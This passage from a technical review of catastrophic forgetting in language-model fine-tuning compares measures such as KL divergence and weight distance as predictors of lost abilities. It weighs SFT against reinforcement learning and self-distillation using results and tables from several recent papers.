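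A drift of 97% means the change was almost as large as the original vector. Drift on general maths inputs did not predict forgetting of the learned tasks. Drift on a task's own inputs, measured from when the model had just learned that task, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with forgetting across the 18 combinations of task and method.

The direction of the drift in the hidden state matters too. If the output layer is frozen, the gap between two tokens' logits changes by exactly the dot product of the drift and the difference between the tokens' output rows. If that difference is (1, 0), a drift of (0, 5) leaves the gap unchanged, while a drift of (−0.5, 0) reduces it by 0.5.

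The maths scores also show how a format change can look like lost ability. In all four versions, at most one of the answers the grader could read was wrong. The model with one LoRA solved fewer than half as many problems as the original, although its loss on the reference solutions had fallen. It may have finished only the easier problems, so these results do not prove that its mathematical ability was intact. Wu used one task order and one training run per method.

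Drift can also make probe results misleading. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probe accuracy fell nearly to chance after 1,500 more training steps, but the probes worked again once the researchers realigned the new activations with the old ones. Rotation alone corrected about half of the drift. A probe may therefore fail only because the information has moved.

In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained new probes to test whether the old classes could still be separated. They call forgetting shallow if a new probe can separate them and deep if it cannot. Pretrained image classifiers showed almost no deep forgetting. But in their theory, without replay, the remaining signal survives only in directions that the new task does not use, where weight decay gradually erases it by shrinking all weights slightly at each step. If each step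 removes 0.01% of the signal, about 37% is left after 10,000 steps.

### Repair after training or prevention

Forgetting is easiest to reverse when the update has moved many old memories in the same way and left the differences between them intact. Brief retraining on some old examples can then restore old facts that those examples don't contain. Editing the weights without old data is less reliable. Zheng and colleagues tried subtracting part of the new task's update. When they kept accuracy on the new questions above 99%, accuracy on the old ones rose only from 11% to 23%.

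Changes specific to each fact are harder to undo because no single correction fits them all, and preventing the common shift doesn't stop them. Palit and colleagues prevented the collapse in their two-layer network by blocking the shared direction throughout training, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the block. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50% at the lowest point of the collapse, but only from 54% to 62% at the end of training. A method that looks effective early in fine-tuning may therefore mostly prevent damage that would have reversed anyway.

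Hidden knowledge can also return unintentionally. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) removed selected knowledge from a small network and then fine-tuned it on unrelated data. The knowledge could re-emerge, largely because the fine-tuning reversed the weight changes that had removed it.

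## Which measure of change best predicts what a model loses?

Developers can't test a language model on everything it could do before fine-tuning, so they would benefit from a measure that tracks forgetting during training. The easiest to compute is how far the weights have moved. Shenfeld and colleagues compared several measures of change and found that forgetting followed the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers on the new task. They call this relationship an empirical forgetting law.

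### Three language tasks and a robot arm

They first compared SFT with reinforcement learning by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and software tool use, giving both methods the same prompts. For SFT on maths, DeepSeek's R1 wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem, and the team kept one that reached the right answer. GPT-4o did the same for chemistry. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for success and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They also trained OpenVLA-7B, a model that controls a simulated robot arm, to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

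Reinforcement learning raised scores on the new task while scores on old tasks hardly changed. SFT could not match those new-task scores without losing old abilities. In maths, even small gains came with sharp losses, while in chemistry and tool use the losses grew steep only as the model approached its highest accuracy. Repeating SFT on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off regardless of size.

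### A toy problem with many correct answers

Training language models hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so the team built a small substitute task called ParityMNIST. A three-layer network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, all five even digits count as correct. The team first trained the network on 500 digit pictures and 500 clothing pictures, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

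Because many answers are correct, two networks can be equally accurate and yet differ greatly in how far they have moved from the original. Here is an invented example for a picture of a 4:

| Network | Probability of "0" | Each other even digit | Each odd digit | Accuracy (%) | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 90 | – |
| Fine-tuned, answers spread out | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 99 | 0.14 |
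| Fine-tuned, nearly always "0" | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 99 | 2.01 |

The KL column shows forward KL, which puts the original distribution first. The last network has learned the task no better than the one above it, but it has dropped four acceptable answers.

SFT in this experiment pushed the network towards that kind of solution. One set of SFT labels assigned 0 to every even digit and 1 to every odd digit, and another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer. The team varied the learning rate, its schedule and the length of training, and tested the networks partway through, which gave about 500 results per method. They fitted a quadratic curve predicting forgetting from each measure of change and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

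| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Outputs on the new task: forward KL | 0.96 |
| Outputs on the new task: reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Outputs on the new task: total variation | 0.80 |
| Outputs on the new task: Euclidean distance | 0.56 |
| Weights: distance weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weights: strength of the strongest singular direction | 0.58 |
| Weights: sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
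| Activations: Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Activations: sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |

When forgetting was plotted against forward KL, the results of SFT and reinforcement learning fell on a single curve. The two sets of SFT labels led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but their results fell on that curve too.

All these figures come from the toy problem. Shenfeld and colleagues write that no weight measure tracked forgetting consistently in any of their experiments, but they don't publish this comparison for language models. The table also omits the plain Euclidean length of the update. The Fisher-weighted distance scored surprisingly low, given that the team calculated it on old-task inputs, where the quadratic rule ties it directly to lost performance. The updates may have been too large for that rule to hold, or the team's estimate of the Fisher matrix may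 have been too crude.

In the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation. The team attributes the weaker fit to noise in its estimates and notes that the errors around the curve average zero. But errors around a least-squares curve with a constant term always average zero, so that average can't show whether the weaker fit comes from noise or from a missing cause.

### Oracle labels and four training objectives

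If the divergence determines forgetting, SFT with well-chosen labels should cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning. To test this, the team calculated, for every picture, the distribution closest to the original network's that includes only correct labels. They set the probabilities of the wrong digits to zero and scaled up the rest to add up to 1. For the original network in the example, each even digit would get 0.2. SFT on labels drawn from these "oracle" distributions caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another experiment, SFT on the answers of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off.

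These experiments deliberately change the labels, so they give stronger evidence than a correlation would that the choice of solution matters. But they don't isolate KL as the cause, because oracle labels require smaller corrections and so probably also reduce the size of the weight update and the change in activations. Developers also can't easily make such labels for a language model, which has too many possible answers to list.

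The team then asked what keeps the divergence small in reinforcement learning: training on the model's own answers, or learning from wrong answers as well as right ones. To separate the two, they trained on the chemistry questions with four objectives:

| Objective | Source of the answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No | Low |
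| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |
| SFT | Other models | No | High |

GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce reached the same accuracy as the other two methods with a much smaller divergence. This result counts against an explanation by Lai and colleagues, who had given the credit to learning from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that training on a model's own answers leads to the closest correct solution.

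### Sparse updates and rounding

Reinforcement learning might also cause less forgetting because it changes fewer weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that 86% of the weights in DeepSeek-R1-Zero were unchanged after reinforcement learning, whereas SFT typically left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The paper concluded that changing only a small share of the weights is intrinsic to reinforcement learning.

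Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity in their own models' updates to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores only two or three significant digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.004 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.75 leaves it unchanged after rounding. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically but their updates were no longer sparse.

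Rounding affects reinforcement learning more because its steps are usually smaller. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and attributes the sparsity of the weight updates to the combination of low learning rates and bfloat16. Zhu and colleagues point out that the gaps between bfloat16 values grow with the size of the weight, so counting every change below a fixed cutoff as zero gives misleading totals. When they adapted the count to the format, they still found far more unchanged weights after reinforcement learning than after SFT. This difference in stored weights may show only that the individual steps were small.

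### Tests of the KL law on other models

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tests the law on models that learned new facts from either 5,000 invented news articles or 3,226 biomedical documents. For each model and document collection, it compares six fine-tuned versions, measuring the KL divergence per token on the training documents and the loss of ability on two benchmarks.

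| Model | Documents | Correlation with forgetting, instructions | Correlation with forgetting, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

None of these correlations is significant at the 5% level, which with only six points requires a magnitude above about 0.81. A measured value of +0.50 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.9. Still, if forward KL explained 71% of the variation here, as it did in the original language-model result, correlations near −0.55 would be very unlikely unless the six versions covered only a narrow range of divergences.

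One result suggests how the law could fail. Ordinary fine-tuning on the biomedical documents left Llama's instruction-following score unchanged at 85.3, while training it on its own rephrasings of those documents lowered the score to 75.3. A model should need to change its probabilities less to fit its own wording, so the version that forgot more may well have had the smaller divergence. Padmanabhan and colleagues do not report the individual divergences needed to check this.

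KL may be more useful as a coarse warning. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes 48 ways of fine-tuning Mistral, with different datasets, learning rates and numbers of trained weights. Most resulted in a KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 per token from the starting model. Above 0.3, the model's helpfulness score collapsed. Some later theory still relies on the more precise law. For example, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes it to derive how much extra forgetting a training method should cause.

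A single divergence also cannot show which abilities a model will lose. Padmanabhan and colleagues found a better guide in the model's training history, since the abilities that had improved most during instruction and safety training tended to decline most during later fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, that earlier training had raised the instruction-following score from 57.2 to 80.7, and fine-tuning on the news articles cut it to 65.8. The score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks had risen only from 49.5 to 53.7, and it fell to 52.3. Across seven benchmarks, the earlier gain and the later loss correlated at 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and at 0.56 in a fourth. These correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the score measured just before the later fine-tuning, and an error that raises that score makes both look larger.

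### One degradation curve

*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (ICML 2026) argues that many methods for stabilising fine-tuning only slow it down. If we plot a model's loss on the new task against its general ability throughout training, runs under the same conditions follow one curve, a pattern the paper calls trajectory lock-in. These methods move a model along the curve more slowly, so it retains more general ability after a given number of steps, but the advantage disappears when we compare models that have learned the new task equally well.

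The experiments by Padmanabhan and colleagues may be an example. The table shows their results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B and the news articles. For the second version of full fine-tuning, they chose a learning rate to limit forgetting.

| Method | Questions about the news | Instructions followed | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 |
| All weights, rate chosen for learning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 |
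| All weights, rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 |
| LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 |
| Context distillation | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 |

LoRA seems to protect old abilities here only in comparison with the first version of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning with a different learning rate did slightly better than LoRA on all three tests. Context distillation changes the objective by training the model to predict a sentence without the preceding text as the original model predicted it with that text. It learned more of the news than either version of full fine-tuning and kept roughly as much of the old abilities as the gentler one, so it appears to improve on the trade-off curve between learning and forgetting.

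The ICML paper also describes a "drift paradox", in which updates of similar length can leave models with very different general abilities. It attributes lock-in to curvature, which pushes updates towards directions that damage broad abilities. To leave the curve, the update has to turn towards flatter directions while fitting the new task equally well. Shortening every step equally does not change the update's direction, which would explain why it only delays the damage.

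### What the length of an update can tell

Weight distance predicted forgetting better in a study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, than in ParityMNIST. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned CLIP to recognise land use in satellite photos or breeds of pets, then measured retention, the share of its original accuracy that the model kept on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images. Across 48 runs, the length of the update relative to the original weights had a rank correlation of −0.84 with retention. The similarity between the model's internal representations of the new images before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.96. Xia could not show that this difference was statistically reliable, because the 48 runs covered only 16 distinct configurations.

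The learning rate explains much of why update length predicted forgetting. Higher rates made updates longer and usually increased forgetting, so length ranked most runs correctly. Length failed as a predictor when runs changed different parts of the model. Training only the last block of the image encoder at a high learning rate moved the weights further than one of the full fine-tunes, yet the model retained 83.8% of its original accuracy, compared with 22.3% after the full fine-tune.

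In a later test on pictures of textures, Xia compared runs whose new-task accuracy was within two percentage points of the best. The run with the smallest weight change had a retention of 23.0%, while the highest retention among these runs was 86.2%. A developer can therefore use the size of the weight change to follow one training run, or to compare runs that differ only in learning rate or duration, but it is a poor basis for choosing between training methods or sets of layers. This fits the conclusion of Awasthi and colleagues that the overlap of directions matters more than staying close to the starting weights.

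### Why the new task might predict losses elsewhere

A divergence measured on the old task needs no special explanation. As in the derivation of the quadratic rule, it equals the rise in loss if the model had fully learned that task, a result that *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) also reaches. For answers that earn a reward, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a limit:

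drop in average reward ≤ B √(H D / 2)

Here B is the range of the reward, H is the length of the answer in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. For rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.001 limits the drop to 0.32. At 0.02, which was near the bottom of the range for Mistral, the limit is 1.41, which is more than the reward can drop.

Both results require old-task prompts. New-task prompts can replace them only if the update affects the two tasks in similar proportions. The table applies the quadratic rule (half the curvature times the squared length) to three steps, each 0.1 long.

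| Curvature for the new task | Curvature for the old task | Divergence on the new task | Divergence on the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The length is the same in every row, so it can't predict how the damage differs between them. The new-task divergence is correct in the first row, predicts damage that doesn't occur in the second, and misses nearly all the damage in the third.

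The first row may be common for two reasons. One is that, to a first approximation, a gradient step cannot move the weights in a direction that has no effect on the new answers, so any movement during training should affect the new-task divergence at least slightly. The other is that tasks that share features tend to share sensitive directions. Shenfeld and colleagues found some evidence of this in ParityMNIST. They compared each training step with the gradient of the loss on clothing pictures, and found that steps with a larger divergence on digits pointed more towards higher loss on clothing. They acknowledge that they cannot yet explain the mechanism.

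Measuring change on the wrong inputs can miss the damage. Updating the memory table that Wu tested changes the model mainly on inputs that contain the stored token sequences, so tests on other inputs missed most of the effect. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* similarly argues that limiting divergence on new data prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old data.

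Refusals could be an important example of the table's third row. A harmless dataset contains no dangerous requests, so the model's answers on that dataset might change little while its responses to dangerous requests change a lot. None of the six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used for language models measures refusals. Researchers could test this possibility by measuring the divergence on the new task, on a sample of general prompts and on dangerous requests during the same runs, then checking which best predicts the rate of unsafe replies.

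## Does training on a model's own outputs change it less?

Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused little forgetting. They attribute this to on-policy training, which they say keeps a model's answers close to its original ones. Later studies disagree about how much this helps. In some, a lower learning rate protected old abilities about as well as on-policy training did, and in others on-policy methods caused substantial forgetting.

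### The closest correct solution

Suppose a model answers a question with A, B or C at probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only B and C are correct. If we sample many answers and discard every A, 75% of the remaining answers are B and 25% are C. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that give only correct answers, this filtered one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, measured as KL(new ‖ original).

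Let p be the original distribution, p(S) the total probability it gives to correct answers (here 0.4), and q any distribution that is always correct. Then

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖filtered p) + ln(1/p(S))

The last term is ln 2.5, or about 0.92, for every q. The term before it is zero only if q is the filtered distribution. For fixed labels that are always C, it is ln 4, which brings the total to ln 10, or about 2.30. A model that matched either distribution would always be right, but the one that matched the fixed labels would have moved two and a half times as far.

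The formula also shows that a model has to change more to learn a task it rarely gets right. The closest correct solution has a divergence of 0.22 if the original model is right 80% of the time, and 4.6 if it is right 1% of the time.

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward resembles repeated filtering. The policy gradient, the direction that raises the average reward fastest, is also the direction that best fits the model to its own current correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that if the model fully fits the filtered answers in each round before writing new ones, it converges to the closest correct solution it can represent. The result still holds with small fitting errors if their sum over all rounds is finite. The proof also requires that the distributions the model can represent form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class, and they acknowledge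 that neural networks generally don't meet this condition.

Ordinary training also takes small gradient steps instead of fitting the filtered answers fully. In the example, if the model has one adjustable logit per answer, each step raises a correct answer's logit in proportion to its current probability. B's logit therefore rises three times as fast as C's at first, and the gap between them widens. The table compares three models that are each right 99% of the time.

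| Training | A (wrong) | B | C | KL, trained model first | KL, original first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fit to filtered answers | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 2.09 |
| Small policy-gradient steps | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.02 | 2.20 |
| Labels that nearly always say C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 2.16 | 3.25 |

With more training, the policy-gradient model would end up always answering B, at a divergence of 1.20. That is much closer to the original than the model trained on C, but it is not the closest solution. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a simple classifier in which exact policy gradients avoid this problem, keeping equally good answers equally likely if they start that way. SFT also fits the style preferences in its labels, which can disturb earlier predictions even when every label is correct.

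The theorem minimises the divergence with the trained model as the first argument, but the divergence that best predicted forgetting in the experiments had the original model first. This second divergence is infinite for any model that never answers A, because the original model often did. At a fixed accuracy, the filtered proportions minimise both divergences, so the closest solution is the same for either one in this example. A neural network that cannot represent those proportions might have a different closest solution for each divergence.

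### Evidence that fresh answers help

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026; not the Chen group that measured basins) provides some of the strongest evidence for on-policy training. The team trained Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and safety. For SFT, a 70-billion-weight Llama model wrote the training answers, and the team kept only the correct ones. The table shows the results for the two larger models, in percentage points.

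| Model and new task | SFT, gain | SFT, loss elsewhere | GRPO, gain | GRPO, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

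REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without GRPO's reward scaling, also caused little forgetting in most cases, so GRPO's low forgetting did not depend on that scaling. Removing GRPO's penalty on divergence from the original model made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

The team then varied how recently the model had written its training answers. In one version, the original model wrote five answers per question, and the team trained it on the correct ones. Because these answers come from the filtered distribution in the theorem, training on them should have led to the closest solution. But Llama-3.2-1B, trained this way on knowledge questions, lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO. When Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, they matched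 or exceeded SFT's accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting.

A likely explanation is that repeated training on a few stored answers makes them far too probable, so the model overshoots the filtered distribution. This fits the divergences on the knowledge questions, which were 39.3 for the model trained on its own stored answers, 48.4 for ordinary SFT and 4.1 for GRPO. These results also weaken the KL law, because the model trained on its own stored answers forgot more than the SFT model despite a smaller divergence. Across the two smaller models and all their tasks and methods, divergence and forgetting correlated at only 0.52.

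### Two humps and a missing target

Chen and colleagues explain their results using a distribution with two peaks, one for old behaviour and one for new. The two methods minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions, so SFT penalises the model for giving training answers low probability, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty penalises it for giving answers that are unlikely under the target distribution.

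In their simulation, when the model could represent only one hump, SFT retained slightly more of the old behaviour. For the same gain on the new task, overlap with the old hump fell by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under reinforcement learning. When the model started with two humps, overlap fell by 0.12 under SFT and by almost nothing under reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning could move the second hump and leave the first in place. Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new target was farther away.

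Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. Let β be the share of the model's probability on the old hump. If the humps don't overlap and SFT uses only new data, the loss is

ln(1/(1 − β)) + the error on the new hump

The first term is 0.69 when β is 0.5, 0.11 when β is 0.1, and zero when β is zero. Training therefore removes the old behaviour even if the model already represents it perfectly. In their version of reinforcement learning, the best β equals the old behaviour's share of the target. If the old hump is already correct, the pull on it shrinks roughly as e^(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the humps in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 when δ is 4 and 0.0003 when δ is 8.

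However, the target in their reinforcement learning already includes the old behaviour, and the target in their SFT does not. When they add old examples to the SFT data, SFT retains the old behaviour in the same proportion as those examples. The theorems therefore compare two targets more than they compare two sources of training answers. They also don't explain why GRPO forgot so little without a KL penalty, because the equivalence between reinforcement learning and this objective depends on that penalty. Finally, their theoretical model has no prompts, whereas a real language model can use the prompt to tell an old task from a new one.

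The analysis also shows that on-policy sampling can protect only behaviour that the model still produces often enough to appear in training. If the old behaviour makes up 1% of the model's outputs, a batch of 64 contains no example of it 53% of the time. Replacing 5% of the samples with old examples reduces this to 2%.

### Learning rate against authorship

SFT and reinforcement learning differ in much more than who writes the answers. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated that factor using distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for every token, while in off-policy distillation the teacher does both. Their main student was Llama-3.2-1B, and its teachers were 8-billion-weight Llama models, each trained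 on one of three subjects: medical questions, science questions or arithmetic puzzles. They independently varied which model wrote the text, the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, and the learning rate, with three runs per combination.

The best average accuracy on the new tasks was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points with either model's text. When the teacher was the first argument of the divergence, the lower rate avoided most of the forgetting without reducing accuracy on the new task. In a finer comparison of learning rates on the arithmetic task, the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting than the student's in nearly every pair of runs.

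Students trained on their own text also scored 10% to 15% higher on a harder version of the arithmetic puzzle. This training could keep them from copying the teacher's irrelevant habits too. When the team told the teacher to reason in Spanish, students usually switched to Spanish, but those trained on their own text mostly kept to English if the student came first in the divergence.

This is strong evidence that training a model on text it wrote itself does not by itself prevent forgetting, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence against the closest-solution argument, because the student had to match the same teacher in both versions. In reinforcement learning, many different correct answers can earn the reward, and the argument is about which of them the model learns to give. The typical teacher answer was also short, at 94 to 135 tokens. With answers of about 622 tokens, on-policy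 training gave the best mathematics accuracy at the lower learning rate, but the team ran each version only once. The learning rate still determined how much the model forgot.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach questioned the comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning more directly in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026). They repeated the experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B had lost 38.5 points after SFT on knowledge questions. With different training settings, SFT matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting. In another experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and lowered the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per step). The model scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on its old abilities.

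Chen and colleagues also tried a lower learning rate in models trained on their own stored answers, but these models didn't reach the same new-task accuracy even after ten passes through the data. Lower rates may therefore not work for every model and task. The learning rate also can't easily explain the whole gap in forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues found between SFT and reinforcement learning. They tried SFT at rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ and reinforcement learning at 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and only SFT caused heavy forgetting. But the same rate can change a model by different amounts under the two methods, and even lower rates might have helped SFT.

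### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but developers often have only example answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses those examples for on-policy training. A student copy of the model answers a question without seeing an example answer. A teacher copy receives the same question with an example answer and computes probabilities for each token the student wrote. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

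Qwen2.5-7B chose the right software tool in 42% of cases without an example and in 100% with one. The example contained the correct call, which makes the 100% less impressive, but the team checked 50 explanations from the teacher (the model given the example) and found the reasoning valid in all of them. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT. The student is trained to match the teacher, but it could end up nearer to the original model or farther from it than the teacher is. When the team taught one model three skills in sequence, the model kept the earlier skills with SDFT, but with SFT it lost much of each skill once training on the next began.

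Joshi and colleagues repeated two stages of that sequence, science followed by tool use. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches in the second stage, SFT preserved science and general abilities about as well as SDFT. SDFT was less sensitive to its settings, but when they chose settings only by new-task accuracy, it too could lose many old abilities for a small extra gain on the new task.

*Denser ≠ Better* compares GRPO with a related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), by training on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. SDPO learned faster at first. With a teacher that stayed fixed during each task, it raised the score on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. But after all four tasks, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. GRPO finished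 above the original model in every category.

The results depended heavily on how the teacher was updated during training. When its weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's at every step, the model's scores fell to near zero after the third task. *Denser ≠ Better* attributes such failures partly to a loop in which the student copies the teacher's quirks and the updated teacher then reinforces them. In a separate experiment on mathematics alone, the same 5% updates gave an average score of 65.3 across five benchmarks. Moving the teacher only every ten steps, by an equivalent amount, raised the average to 71.8.

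The paper also proves that the target of self-distillation is generally farther from the original model than necessary. The excess is the divergence between the teacher's distribution and the closest one to the original with the same success rate. In the example with answers A, B and C, suppose the teacher is given C as its example and assigns a probability of 0.25 to B and 0.75 to C. Its divergence from the original is 1.47, while the filtered distribution's is 0.92. The excess of 0.55 comes from shifting probability from B to C, the answer in the example, although both are equally correct.

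These results are compatible with those for SDFT because the two papers compared self-distillation with different methods. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it caused less forgetting than SFT, while *Denser ≠ Better* found that it caused more than reinforcement learning. Self-distillation may fall between the two, since its teacher steers the model toward particular answers but usually stays closer to the original model than an outside author would. This ranking is uncertain because the papers used different versions of self-distillation and SFT does better with gentler settings.

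### Sequences of unfamiliar tasks

Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting comes from training on a single task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* tested five tasks in sequence, covering medical images, navigation, visual mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The team chose recent datasets on which the original model, Qwen3-VL-4B, did poorly, to reduce the chance that it had already learned similar material. The table shows average accuracy in percent. GSPO is a later alternative to GRPO.

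| Method | Each task, just after learning it | All five tasks, at the end | Drop in points | Other benchmarks (59.5 before training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 | 50.9 |

The average drop includes the fifth task, which had no later training to make the model forget it, so the average drop on the first four was a quarter larger. After GRPO, navigation accuracy ended at 15.3%, below the 20.8% the model scored before any training. Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than SFT by every measure in the table. These results refute the claim that reinforcement learning causes no forgetting, but support the claim that it usually causes less.

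Unfamiliar tasks could explain part of the difference from earlier studies. A model that rarely succeeds has to move farther to reach the closest correct solution, and the simulation by Chen and colleagues also showed more forgetting for distant targets. But low initial accuracy is not enough to cause forgetting. In their experiments, GRPO raised Llama's arithmetic score by 60.4 points without any loss elsewhere. The number of tasks trained in sequence probably matters too, because small changes from each task can add up, and reinforcement learning on a later task doesn't reward preserving an earlier one.

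### What could settle the dispute

The studies disagree less if we separate the training target from who wrote the text. Rewarding any correct answer lets a model stay close to its original behaviour, while a fixed answer or a teacher makes it move towards something more specific. Fresh samples prevent the model from fitting a few stored answers too closely. The learning rate affects how far the model moves in either case, which would explain why Piskorz and colleagues found almost no effect of authorship when they kept the target the same.

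An experiment could test this by combining two targets (a reward or a fixed teacher) with two sources of text (fresh or stored answers) at several learning rates. Researchers would have to compare forgetting at equal new-task accuracy, and choose each method's settings by both how much the model learns and how much it retains. They should also repeat the experiment over a sequence of tasks, since the advantage of on-policy training after one task may shrink after five.

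Until someone runs that comparison, a developer with a fixed set of good answers has reason to try SFT at lower learning rates first. On-policy training takes more computing because the model must write new text throughout, and the developer still has to test old abilities afterward.

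## How well do methods that keep updates small work?

The simplest way to keep an update small is to lower the learning rate. Developers can also penalise movement away from the pretrained model, restrict which changes training can make, or shrink the update afterwards. All of these usually reduce forgetting, but so does training less. A fair test therefore compares each method with an ordinarily trained model that has learned the new task equally well.

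Suppose both losses are quadratic and training moves the weights in a straight line from the minimum of the old loss to the minimum of the new one. After a fraction a of the distance, the model has made 1 − (1 − a)² of the possible improvement on the new task and suffered a² of the damage that the full update would do to the old one. Halfway along, it has 75% of the improvement and 25% of the damage. The last tenth of the distance adds 1% of the improvement and 19% of the damage. Almost any method that makes an update slightly smaller will therefore look good next to the full update.

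### Limits on weight movement

After T steps at learning rate η, the update equals −η times the sum of the T gradients. If no gradient is longer than G, the update is no longer than ηTG. A lower learning rate lowers this limit by reducing η, and early stopping lowers it by reducing T. In the distillation experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, a lower learning rate avoided most of the forgetting without hurting performance on the new task, but some models in other studies could not learn the new task at a low rate.

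A penalty on distance from the starting weights limits movement more directly. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed one for image models in 2018, known as L2-SP (SP stands for "starting point"). Training then minimises

new-task loss + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

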